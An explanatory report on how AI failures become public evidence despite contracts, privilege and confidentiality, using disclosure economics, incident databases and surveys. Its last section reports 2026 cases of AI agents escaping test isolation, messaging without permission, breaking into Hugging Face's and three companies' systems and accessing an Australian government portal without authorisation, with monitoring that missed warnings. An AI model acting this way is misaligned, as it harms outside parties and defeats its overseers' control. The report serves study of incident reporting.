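# Building evidence about AI failures when contracts and incidents stay confidential

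## What has to happen before an AI failure becomes evidence

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure caused harm, or broke a limit that someone had set for it. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm and a coding agent deleting a database it had been told to leave alone. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, often because somebody caught it in time. Near misses matter partly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

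Definitions of an incident differ. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, also accepts "near harm" events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor but files events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), who set out both of these definitions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that common sense would call serious.

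The facts about an incident are usually split between the provider, which develops or sells the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work or offers it to customers. If a hospital buys a triage system from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the provider. Often the deployer sees the harm while the provider knows what changed in the last update, so neither has all the facts. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long-standing systems for collecting such facts and learning from them. AI mostly lacks such systems, and what outsiders know depends on what the provider and deployer disclose.

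### One failure and the steps it must pass

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to sort referral letters by urgency. The system marks a suspected cancer as routine, and nobody has noticed the failure yet.

Someone has to notice an AI failure before it can become evidence. A failure may cause no crash or alarm, only a patient waiting ten weeks instead of two. A doctor who spots the delay may blame a busy department, which is why Mengesha and colleagues treat attribution, the moment when somebody recognises a harm as an AI failure, as a separate hurdle. Companies' own monitoring seems to play a small part in the cases that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of 480 such incidents, or 5%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that in 19 of 36 public incidents no monitoring alert had fired, and people discovered the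 problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. These figures don't show how often companies notice failures, because a firm that catches a fault early and quietly fixes it probably never enters either sample. The second sample is also small and leans towards cases with documented harm.

Then someone has to write the failure down. The doctor might only mention the misfiled letter to a colleague over lunch, which leaves no record. Filing a report would give the clinic a record, but the clinic may not want one. Wei and Heim note that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear an opponent will use it in a later lawsuit.

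The record also has to leave the organisation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 publicly known AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents there, or 1.7%. That understates what companies disclose overall, because securities filings exist to warn investors about financial risks and companies can disclose incidents elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during safety tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Individual employees have less freedom to disclose. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for users' accounts of AI systems behaving deceptively, warns that confidentiality may prevent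 professional developers from sharing their transcripts.

Last, a researcher has to find the record and be able to use it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, public databases over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain loudly, and tend to miss slow harms spread thinly over many people. A ten-week wait at one clinic would be unlikely to appear in one. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a US government reporting hub, that incidents collected from the media are probably a small fraction of the total. They offered no measurement, but the steps above make this easy to believe. Even a case that reaches a database may lack details an engineer would need, such as which version of the system was running.

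### Why the number of visible failures can mislead

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose that AI systems in one industry fail 1,000 times in a year. People notice 60% of the failures, which is 600. They record 30% of those, which is 180. Organisations disclose 20% of the recorded ones, and researchers can use everything disclosed:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 36 visible failures

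Suppose that a new law doubles the share disclosed, from 20% to 40%. The next year researchers see 72 failures. A newspaper could truthfully report that known AI failures had doubled, although no system had become less safe. If better systems had also cut real failures to 500, the count would have stayed at 36 and nobody outside would have seen the improvement. The count is the number of real failures multiplied by each share, so a researcher cannot tell from the count alone which of these changed.

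Most steps of this chain have been measured in real hospitals. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm to Medicare patients itself, then asked the hospitals what they had done about each event. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the answers covered 266 events. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them in any reporting or surveillance system, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16%. Hospitals had captured the remaining 94 events. The most common reason for missing an event was that staff did not think of it as harm.

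Hospitals disclosed even fewer events than they captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. Hospitals reported 5 of those 15 and volunteered 7 of the other 79. In total, they disclosed 12 of 266 events, about 4.5%. This is close to the invented 3.6% only by luck, but the order of magnitude is worth remembering because hospitals have decades of practice at reporting.

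The hospital figures include a jump similar to the one from 36 to 72. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share of harm events captured at 14%, compared with roughly 35% in the later review. Yet patients were hardly any safer. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27% of Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018. The capture rate rose partly because the later review counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Even so, anyone who judged safety by the number of captured events would have been badly misled.

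The inspectors had a known group of patients to count against, which people who study AI usually lack. The equivalent for AI is exposure data, meaning how much a system was used. Dividing incidents by use turns a count into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. The researchers estimated that all conversations of this kind grew from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, even though the number of bad conversations rose.

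These are rough estimates that apply figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, their model gave only a 59% weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen as use grew. But they could hardly have attempted the calculation if OpenAI had not published its figures, and as of May 2026 Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

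### Four sources of secrecy, and who can lift them

Suppose the doctor at the clinic did file a report. Four kinds of rule could still keep it from a researcher, and a different person controls access under each.

The first restrictions are in the contract the clinic signed before anything went wrong. A non-disclosure clause forbids a party from revealing specified information, which may include the system's error rates or the contract itself. If the clinic and the provider later settle a dispute, the settlement may contain another such clause. The parties can release each other from these clauses at any time. If they don't, a court can still order a party to hand over documents, and a legislature can make some kinds of clauses unenforceable, such as those that would stop an employee from going to a regulator.

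Legal privilege protects communications with lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from disclosure to an opponent. If the clinic's lawyers commission the inquiry into the misfiled letter, the resulting report may be privileged. The privilege generally belongs to the client, so the clinic can give it up. A judge can also decide that a particular document never qualified.

A third kind of secrecy applies to records held by public bodies. Freedom-of-information laws let people request these records but exempt some, commonly including trade secrets, which are valuable business information that a company takes steps to keep private. A journalist who asks a public clinic for its AI contract may get it with the prices and performance figures blacked out. The company can consent to releasing them. If it objects, the public body decides whether the exemption applies, and in most systems the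 journalist can appeal to a court or an information commissioner.

Under statutory confidentiality, the law that sets up a reporting scheme also limits who may see the reports or how anyone may use them. Even an official who wants to publish may have no power to do so unless the legislature changes the law or has already allowed exceptions such as anonymised summaries. A law can have much the same effect by not requiring publication. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act go to authorities with no mandate to share them publicly, and that California's law on the most advanced models doesn't require public disclosure either.

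One incident can fall under several of these at once. Even if the provider waives its non-disclosure clause, the lawyers' report stays privileged. Courts can add secrecy as well as remove it. Wei and Heim describe product manufacturers that kept defects from the public through confidential settlements and broad protective orders, which are court orders limiting who may see the documents in a lawsuit.

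### Who pays when the system fails

The contract between the clinic and the provider also determines who bears the loss, mainly through two terms. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified kinds of claims.

Say the clinic pays $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. The provider also indemnifies the clinic against claims that the software infringes somebody's patent. The sorting fault affects dozens of patients, and compensation and repeat appointments cost the clinic $1.5 million. The clinic can recover at most $200,000 from the provider, so at least $1.3 million stays with the clinic or its insurer. If instead a rival software company sues the clinic over a patent and the case costs $500,000, the provider pays all of it if the contract exempts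 the indemnity from the cap, and only $200,000 if it doesn't.

Researchers therefore need both the incident report and the contract. The report could show that the system overlooks urgent letters, and perhaps why, but not that the provider's liability for the fault was capped at $200,000. That cap gives the provider a weaker financial reason to prevent the next failure, though it may still fear losing customers. The contract shows who would pay for a failure, but not whether the system ever fails. With enough pairs of reports and contracts, researchers could test whether providers with low caps have more incidents, or whether deployers with little bargaining power end up bearing the losses.

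### The case for keeping some records closed

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The clinic's incident report contains a patient's medical history, and chatbot transcripts can be just as intimate. Even looking for failures can intrude on people. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists the risk to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after release. A report that explains exactly how someone tricked a system would help the next attacker. A company that spent heavily on a method also does not want an incident report to reveal it to a competitor.

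In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take these objections seriously but think most are manageable. They argue that most of the information they want companies to publish contains no personal data, although detailed usage data might. Companies can describe risks in general terms immediately and withhold the details of a specific weakness until those who can fix it have been warned. Publishing facts that competitors already know does little harm, and companies can give more sensitive ones to the government in confidence, if the government can keep them safe. More broadly, they argue that AI companies currently disclose so little that they could disclose more without giving up much privacy or security. That seems right for summaries and counts, but it is less convincing for the full file on a single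 incident, where the useful details are often the sensitive ones.

Candid internal review is the hardest reason for confidentiality to answer, because secrecy may produce evidence as well as hide it. People who expect blame or a lawsuit write less down. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. What physicians say they would do is weaker evidence than a count of the reports they filed, but the effect could be large. If staff noticed 600 failures, a disclosure rule might raise the share of recorded failures disclosed from 20% to 40% but frighten staff into recording 15% of the failures they noticed instead of 30%. Researchers would then see 600 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 36 failures, the same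 number as before the rule, and the organisations would have 90 records to learn from instead of 180.

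## When companies disclose bad news: models and laboratory experiments

Much of the secrecy around an AI failure is optional, because the clinic and its provider could agree to publish what went wrong with the referral letters. Economists have studied for decades when companies volunteer bad news, and one of their best-known results implies that nearly all companies would do so even if no law required it. But the hospitals that US government inspectors studied volunteered few of the harmful events they had recorded.

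### Why silence should give a company away

Economists call this result unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number, print "at least" some lower number or leave the box blank, but may not lie. Suppose the seller prints "at least six." A buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, buyers should assume that a blank box is empty. A seller who understands this prints the true number.

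The argument also applies to AI failures if the same conditions hold. Imagine five providers of triage systems. One system misfiles 1 urgent letter in every 10,000, another misfiles 2, and so on up to 5. Each provider knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Clinics pay more for a lower rate but can't tell the providers apart.

If all five say nothing, clinics assume each has the average rate, which is 3. The providers with rates of 1 and 2 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent providers is now 4, so the provider with a rate of 3 publishes too. That raises the average of the remaining two to 4.5, so the provider with a rate of 4 publishes. Only the worst provider is still silent, and everyone can infer that its rate is 5.

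Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version with a salesman and a buyer. The same argument works for providers and clinics. No provider will let clinics think its system is worse than it is, because it could prove otherwise. Clinics' guesses also have to be right on average. Since they never underrate a system, they can't overrate one either, so they end up knowing how good each system is.

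The argument holds only if disclosure is free and easy to check, and if outsiders know that the company has something to disclose and treat its silence as bad news. All of these conditions are doubtful for AI incidents. If they held, a law against lying would be enough and regulators could drop reporting duties.

### Companies that may not know

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) set out the mathematics of one answer in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, which is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has learned nothing.

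To see how this stops the unraveling, suppose there are 100 providers and only 50 have ever measured their failure rates, ten at each rate from 1 to 5. The other 50 have the same mix of systems but don't know their own rates. Clinics can't tell who has measured. If the providers with rates of 4 and 5 hide, the silent group contains 20 providers that are hiding and 50 that are ignorant, and its average rate is:

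(10 × 4 + 10 × 5 + 50 × 3) ÷ 70 ≈ 3.4

A provider with a rate of 3 still publishes, because 3 is better than 3.4, but one with a rate of 4 gains by keeping quiet. Even with perfect reasoning, the clinics can't tell which of the silent providers are hiding a bad rate.

Silence becomes more suspicious when more providers have measured their rates. Suppose 90 of the 100 have, with 18 at each rate. If only those with a rate of 5 hide it, the silent group averages (18 × 5 + 10 × 3) ÷ 28, or about 4.3, so providers with a rate of 4 now prefer to publish. The share of informed providers that hide falls from 40% to 20%. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski write the general condition as γ = E[X | ND(γ)], where X is the company's value and the right-hand side is the value investors expect when a company stays silent, if managers hide every value below γ. A manager whose company is worth exactly γ gets the same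 price by disclosing as by staying silent.

An AI company that discloses no incidents may be hiding one, or it may plausibly not have found it yet. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that broke their limits, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its incidents, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. Dye's model also assumes that outsiders know how likely a company is to be informed. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that he doesn't explain how they would know. A clinic choosing a triage system would struggle to estimate that likelihood.

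### Claims that are hard to check

Even a well-informed provider has trouble proving that it has disclosed everything. It can show a clinic the log of one failure, but it can't easily show that there were no others. In Milgrom's model, full disclosure follows only if the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom called that an extreme assumption. He also considered buyers who have time for only some of the evidence. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A provider with 200 test results can be expected to show its best ten to a customer who will read only ten.

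Grossman argued that when a claim is too expensive to check, the seller can promise to pay if the product breaks. Sellers of unreliable products would find that promise expensive, so buyers should be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty. By this reasoning, the liability cap in the clinic's contract is evidence that the triage system is unreliable. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the seller's product. An AI system can also fail because the clinic gave it badly scanned letters. A provider may cap its liability because it can't control what its customers do, so a low cap is only weak evidence of a bad product.

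### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unraveling also requires readers to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game between a sender, who has private information, and a receiver, who must act on what the sender reveals. Suppose the sender has a secret number from 1 to 5 and can show it or leave a blank, but can't lie. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high, while the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. If both players reason as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, the sender shows every number above 1 and the receiver treats a blank as a 1.

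Senders instead disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues asked the players about their beliefs and found that how much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so hiding bad news seems to have been a sensible response to trusting receivers rather than a mistake.

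A moderate amount of trust among clinics is enough to stop the chain of disclosure. In another version of the five-provider example, everyone knows that all five have measured their rates, but half of the clinics take silence to mean the average rate of 3. The other half correctly infer that the providers with rates of 4 and 5 are hiding them, and guess 4.5. The average guess is 3.75, so the provider with a rate of 4 does better by staying silent.

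The finding about feedback is worrying for AI purchasing. A clinic that buys one triage system every five years, and may never learn its true failure rate, gets almost no practice at interpreting a vendor's silence. Insurers see many more cases and might do better. But hospital buyers have far more at stake than laboratory players, so the effect may differ in size for them.

### A reporting decision in numbers

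Suppose the provider does find the fault in its triage system. Reporting it would cost $10 million in repairs, lost sales and legal claims. Concealing it would cost $25 million if somebody discovered it. The chance of discovery is 0.2, so concealing it costs 0.2 × $25 million = $5 million on average. A provider that looks only at average cost stays silent.

Two changes could reverse this. A law could protect the report, for example by stopping opponents from using it in court, which might cut the cost of reporting to $4 million. Or audits and whistleblowers could raise the chance of discovery to 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

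| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | Silence |
| Law protects the report | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | Reporting |
| Discovery is more likely | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5 | Reporting |

The break-even chance of discovery is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of being caught concealing. That is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 without protection and 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 with it. So protection changes the decision only for a provider that puts its chance of discovery between 16% and 40%. A provider that puts it higher would report even without protection, and one that puts it lower would keep quiet even with protection. Even so, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says expert participants suggested safe harbours, which shield those who report from some legal consequences.

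The same arithmetic applies to a fine for failing to report. If the authorities catch only 5% of violations, a $50 million fine adds just $2.5 million to the average cost of silence. That brings the total to $7.5 million, still less than the $10 million cost of reporting. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) builds the same idea into a model of AI vendors. In the model, a reporting duty increases a vendor's effort to prevent harm in proportion to the vendor's exposure to enforcement multiplied by the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on, so a duty with narrow scope or weak follow-up has little effect.

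Real managers consider more than average losses. A manager who would lose their job in a scandal may fear a 20% chance of losing $25 million far more than a certain loss of $5 million, while one who plans to leave next year may not care much about either. Severe failures are also harder to hide, so they are probably more likely to be discovered.

### Whether to look for the fault at all

The provider had to find the fault before it could decide whether to report it. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines the earlier decision of whether to look. The incentive to look depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

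Suppose there is a 20% chance that the triage system has a fault that would cause $20 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the fault, and a repair would cost $2 million. Under strict liability, a provider that skips the test expects to pay 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million. Testing, and repairing the fault if there is one, costs $1 million + 0.2 × $2 million = $1.4 million on average, so the provider tests.

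Under negligence, the provider's liability depends heavily on what courts count as reasonable care. If they ask what the provider should have known, skipping a cheap test is careless and the provider faces the same $4 million. If they ask only whether it acted sensibly on what it did know, a provider that never tested pays nothing, and not knowing saves it $1.4 million.

Secrecy weakens the incentive to test even under strict liability. If victims trace the harm to the provider only 20% of the time, skipping the test costs the provider an average of 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million, which is less than the test costs. A liability cap can have the same effect. With a cap of $1 million, the provider expects to pay the clinic only $0.2 million, although patients who never signed the contract may still be able to sue for more. If researchers find no incident reports from a provider like this, it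 may be because the provider had a financial reason not to look for failures.

### What competitors learn from a report

A company also has to think about its competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that this is a legitimate concern for AI developers, since details of how they use and safeguard their own models could reveal their working methods to rivals.

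*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how safety warnings can leak information to competitors. When an AI lab warns that its model can do something dangerous, a rival learns that the lab has probably made progress, and may speed up its own research. In the model, labs with a lead have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding's example is from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans.

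In Ding's model, paying labs to issue warnings can make a rival speed up more often, even if the share of warnings from advanced labs stays the same. The numbers in this example are invented but fit Ding's equations. Of 1,000 evaluations that found a danger, 600 are at advanced labs and 400 at less advanced ones. At first, each group issues 60 warnings, and the rival speeds up after half of the 120, or 60 times. A subsidy then raises a lab's gain from warning by half. Each group now issues 90 warnings, and the rival speeds up after three-quarters of the 180, or 135 times. Half of the warnings still come from advanced labs, so an official who checked only the number of warnings and their sources would think the subsidy was a success and miss that the rival was speeding up more than twice as often.

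The subsidy could still be worthwhile, because warnings also let others fix the problem. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel can make rivals much less likely to react to each public warning. The whole effect probably matters more for labs racing to build the most advanced models than for the clinic's provider, since a misfiled letter reveals little about anyone's research.

### Free riding on other people's information

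Companies may not share information even when they have nothing to fear from one another. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled companies that exchange information about computer security. In their model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, but each company does even better if it reads what the others send and sends nothing itself. Without a reward for contributing, the exchange breaks down and companies spend too little on security.

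Contract terms have the same problem. A clinic negotiating a liability cap would want to know what caps other clinics got. But sharing its own contract would not help it negotiate, would take lawyers' time and may breach the non-disclosure clause.

Suppose ten clinics could pool their contracts. Each clinic gains $10,000 from every other contract it sees and loses $30,000 by revealing its own. If all ten contribute, each gains 9 × $10,000 − $30,000 = $60,000. A clinic that holds back while the other nine contribute gains $90,000. Holding back saves a clinic $30,000 whatever the others do, so none contributes and they all gain nothing.

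If the pool admitted only contributors, a clinic that withheld its contract would gain nothing instead of $90,000. Getting started would still be a problem, because joining pays only if at least four other clinics have already joined. Removing names from the contracts might help by lowering the cost of revealing them. If that cost fell from $30,000 to $5,000, one other member would be enough.

A large provider, by contrast, already knows the terms it gave to hundreds of customers. It would learn something about its competitors' terms from a pool, but the pool would also help its customers bargain against it.

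### Predictions that field evidence can test

If Dye is right, companies should disclose more bad news when outsiders know that the companies have been looking for it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds in another model that companies disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether the company has any information. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether voluntary disclosures rise after a rule requires AI companies to log incidents but not to publish the logs.

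Disclosures should also come in clusters, because one company's admission makes the silence of similar companies look worse. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. Something similar may have happened in AI in the summer of 2026. According to documents cited in *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a security incident on July 16, Anthropic published an investigation of three incidents on July 30, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on agents in its own tests on August 4. Three dates are weak evidence, though, and these organisations may have started looking for the same problem at the same time.

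Incidents that companies volunteer should be milder than those that outsiders uncover. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that a manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news. Severe incidents create the opposite incentive, because a company that expects exposure may prefer to announce the failure itself. A fair test of whether volunteered incidents are milder would therefore compare incidents that were about equally likely to be exposed.

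Legal protection should bring in few extra reports when an incident is already very likely or very unlikely to be discovered, and more when the likelihood is in between. If researchers tested a scheme only on spectacular failures, it could look useless because those failures would have reached the newspapers anyway. Contract pools open only to contributors should last longer than pools anyone can read, and most of those that fail should fail early, before they have enough members to be worth joining.

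## What incident databases, surveys and the agent incidents of 2026 reveal

Public databases are the easiest place to look for AI failures because somebody has already collected the cases. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three rely mostly on news reports.

### How a case gets into a database

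Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and editors review it before publishing. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe submitting an incident to each. Submitting is voluntary and unrewarded, and few people do it. In May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. The most common sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. So a failure typically entered the database because an English-language journalist wrote about it and one of a few regular contributors saw the article.

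The OECD's monitor took no public submissions when Agarwal and Nene examined it. According to the AI Incident Database, the monitor automatically collects and classifies cases from news reports. It picks up a wide range of events. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), concerns a company reorganisation. The entry's AI-generated explanation calls this a hazard because losing a safety team could plausibly lead to harm and nobody had reported any harm yet. A researcher who counted hazards and incidents together would include the reorganisation.

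By September 2026 the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1697. The exact number of incidents may differ from this identifier, but the collection has more than doubled since May 2024. AIAAIC held 905 cases in May 2024, including controversies in which no system malfunctioned, such as Adobe training an image generator on pictures made with competitors' tools.

The growth of the AI Incident Database is poor evidence that AI is failing more often. Two of the five entries on its front page in September 2026 were about police officers who used a licence-plate camera system to track women. The system apparently worked as designed and the officers abused it. One of those two entries is based on a news story from October 2022, and a third entry is about a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024. Editors add old cases when they come across them, so the database can grow quickly in a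 month with few new failures.

### What the entries leave out

Agarwal and Nene compared the fields that the two databases record for each case and found only six in common: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. AIAAIC adds details such as the sector and the country, while the AI Incident Database adds who was harmed. Agarwal and Nene found neither database detailed enough to analyze causes properly, and they had trouble judging how severe the incidents were. None of the fields they list covers the contract between provider and deployer, or how much anyone used the system. An entry about the clinic would therefore probably leave out the $200,000 liability cap and the number of letters the system had sorted.

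Failures that get no publicity may never enter an incident database. One entry from September 2026 describes an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments, which added a false claim about illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record. The public knows about it because the patient's story reached a national broadcaster. When a doctor corrects a similar mistake before signing the note, the mistake doesn't make the news, although an engineer would learn just as much from it.

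Some incidents also become public only months after they happen. In March 2025, data about applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales ended up in ChatGPT, and the state authority responsible disclosed this in October. A researcher who counted incidents before then would have missed it. Because of such delays, figures for recent months tend to be too low.

It might seem possible to estimate the missing incidents from the overlap between two databases. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If database A lists 600 incidents, B lists 900 and 270 appear in both, the estimate is:

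600 × 900 ÷ 270 = 2,000 incidents

But this works only if every incident has a chance of appearing in either list. Suppose there were 10,000 incidents and newspapers covered 2,000 of them. Two databases that each drew at random from the newspapers would produce these numbers. The researcher would have estimated how many incidents the press covered and missed the other 8,000. The real databases also aren't independent of each other, since AIAAIC was the source of 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries.

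### What companies admit in surveys

Surveys can capture failures that newspapers don't cover, because an executive can admit to one without the company being named. Three large surveys from 2025 asked about AI failures or losses, and their headline figures range from 13% to 99%.

The highest figure comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY, whose Responsible AI Pulse survey asked 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion about losses from AI-related risks. Of those executives, 99% said their company had lost money, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. The question was probably very broad, since nearly everyone said yes. The risks executives named most often included breaking AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which are very different from a triage system misfiling a letter. EY also sells advice on managing AI risk, so it benefits if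 executives think such losses are universal.

*The State of AI* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, asked 1,993 people in 105 countries about their organisations' use of AI. Among those whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third of respondents reported consequences from inaccurate output, a figure more relevant to AI failures. McKinsey's commercial interest is more mixed than EY's. It sells help with adopting AI, so it benefits when clients worry about adopting it badly, but not when they decide against adopting it.

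IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), with research by the Ponemon Institute, has the lowest figure. It covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. IBM sells security software. The sample also included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the 13% doesn't apply to companies in general.

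The 8% is also relevant to the other two surveys, because executives can report only what somebody in the company noticed and passed on to them. Anonymity removes the fear of bad publicity, but it doesn't uncover failures that nobody recognised.

### Why nobody should divide one number by the other

The two sources can't be combined to calculate what share of failures becomes public, because the survey counts companies and the database counts incidents. Suppose an industry has 10,000 companies that use AI. McKinsey's 51% would mean that 5,100 of them had a bad experience. If a database lists 400 incidents for the year, dividing 400 by 5,100 gives about 8%, but this isn't the share of failures that became public, since one company can have several failures.

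The survey counted companies, though, while the database counted events. If each of the 5,100 companies had 20 failures, there were 102,000 failures. The database also contains cases that no company would report in a survey, such as a man making fake nude images of a former neighbour. If only 150 of the 400 entries were failures inside companies, the public share would be 150 ÷ 102,000, or about 0.15%. That is less than a fiftieth of the first answer, and we cannot tell from either source which is closer. The survey and the database may also cover different years and use different definitions.

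A usable rate needs a numerator and denominator drawn from the same set of events. The hospital inspectors met this requirement, as did Allmendinger and colleagues, because both started with a list of known events. A survey could partly meet it by giving companies a fixed definition of an incident and asking how many they had last year and how many of those became public. The answers would still depend on what the companies noticed.

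### How the agent incidents of 2026 came out

In 2026, several AI companies had to explain incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. These cases are too few and unusual to show how common failures are. But the accounts often show when the company noticed the failure and when it told anyone, which databases and surveys don't usually record.

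The best documented case began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an unrelated alert led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at their own agents. They found the connection on July 20, told Hugging Face, and announced it on July 21.

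OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission, and some getting internet access they were not supposed to have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Because the people who could have stopped the failure were not the ones who had noticed it, a survey of OpenAI's executives in June might have found no incident.

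The second case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review and had documented it by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

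Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he complained about the delay and the way OpenAI had sent the notice. His government said the agent had accessed no personal information. It also said it hadn't been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

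Google's case happened in May, when Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during a test by the security firm Irregular. Kerns (2026) explains in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the test was apparently set up wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report, in September. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Journal asked for a comment. They are presumably counting from when Google learned of the break-ins, which happened about four months before the story.

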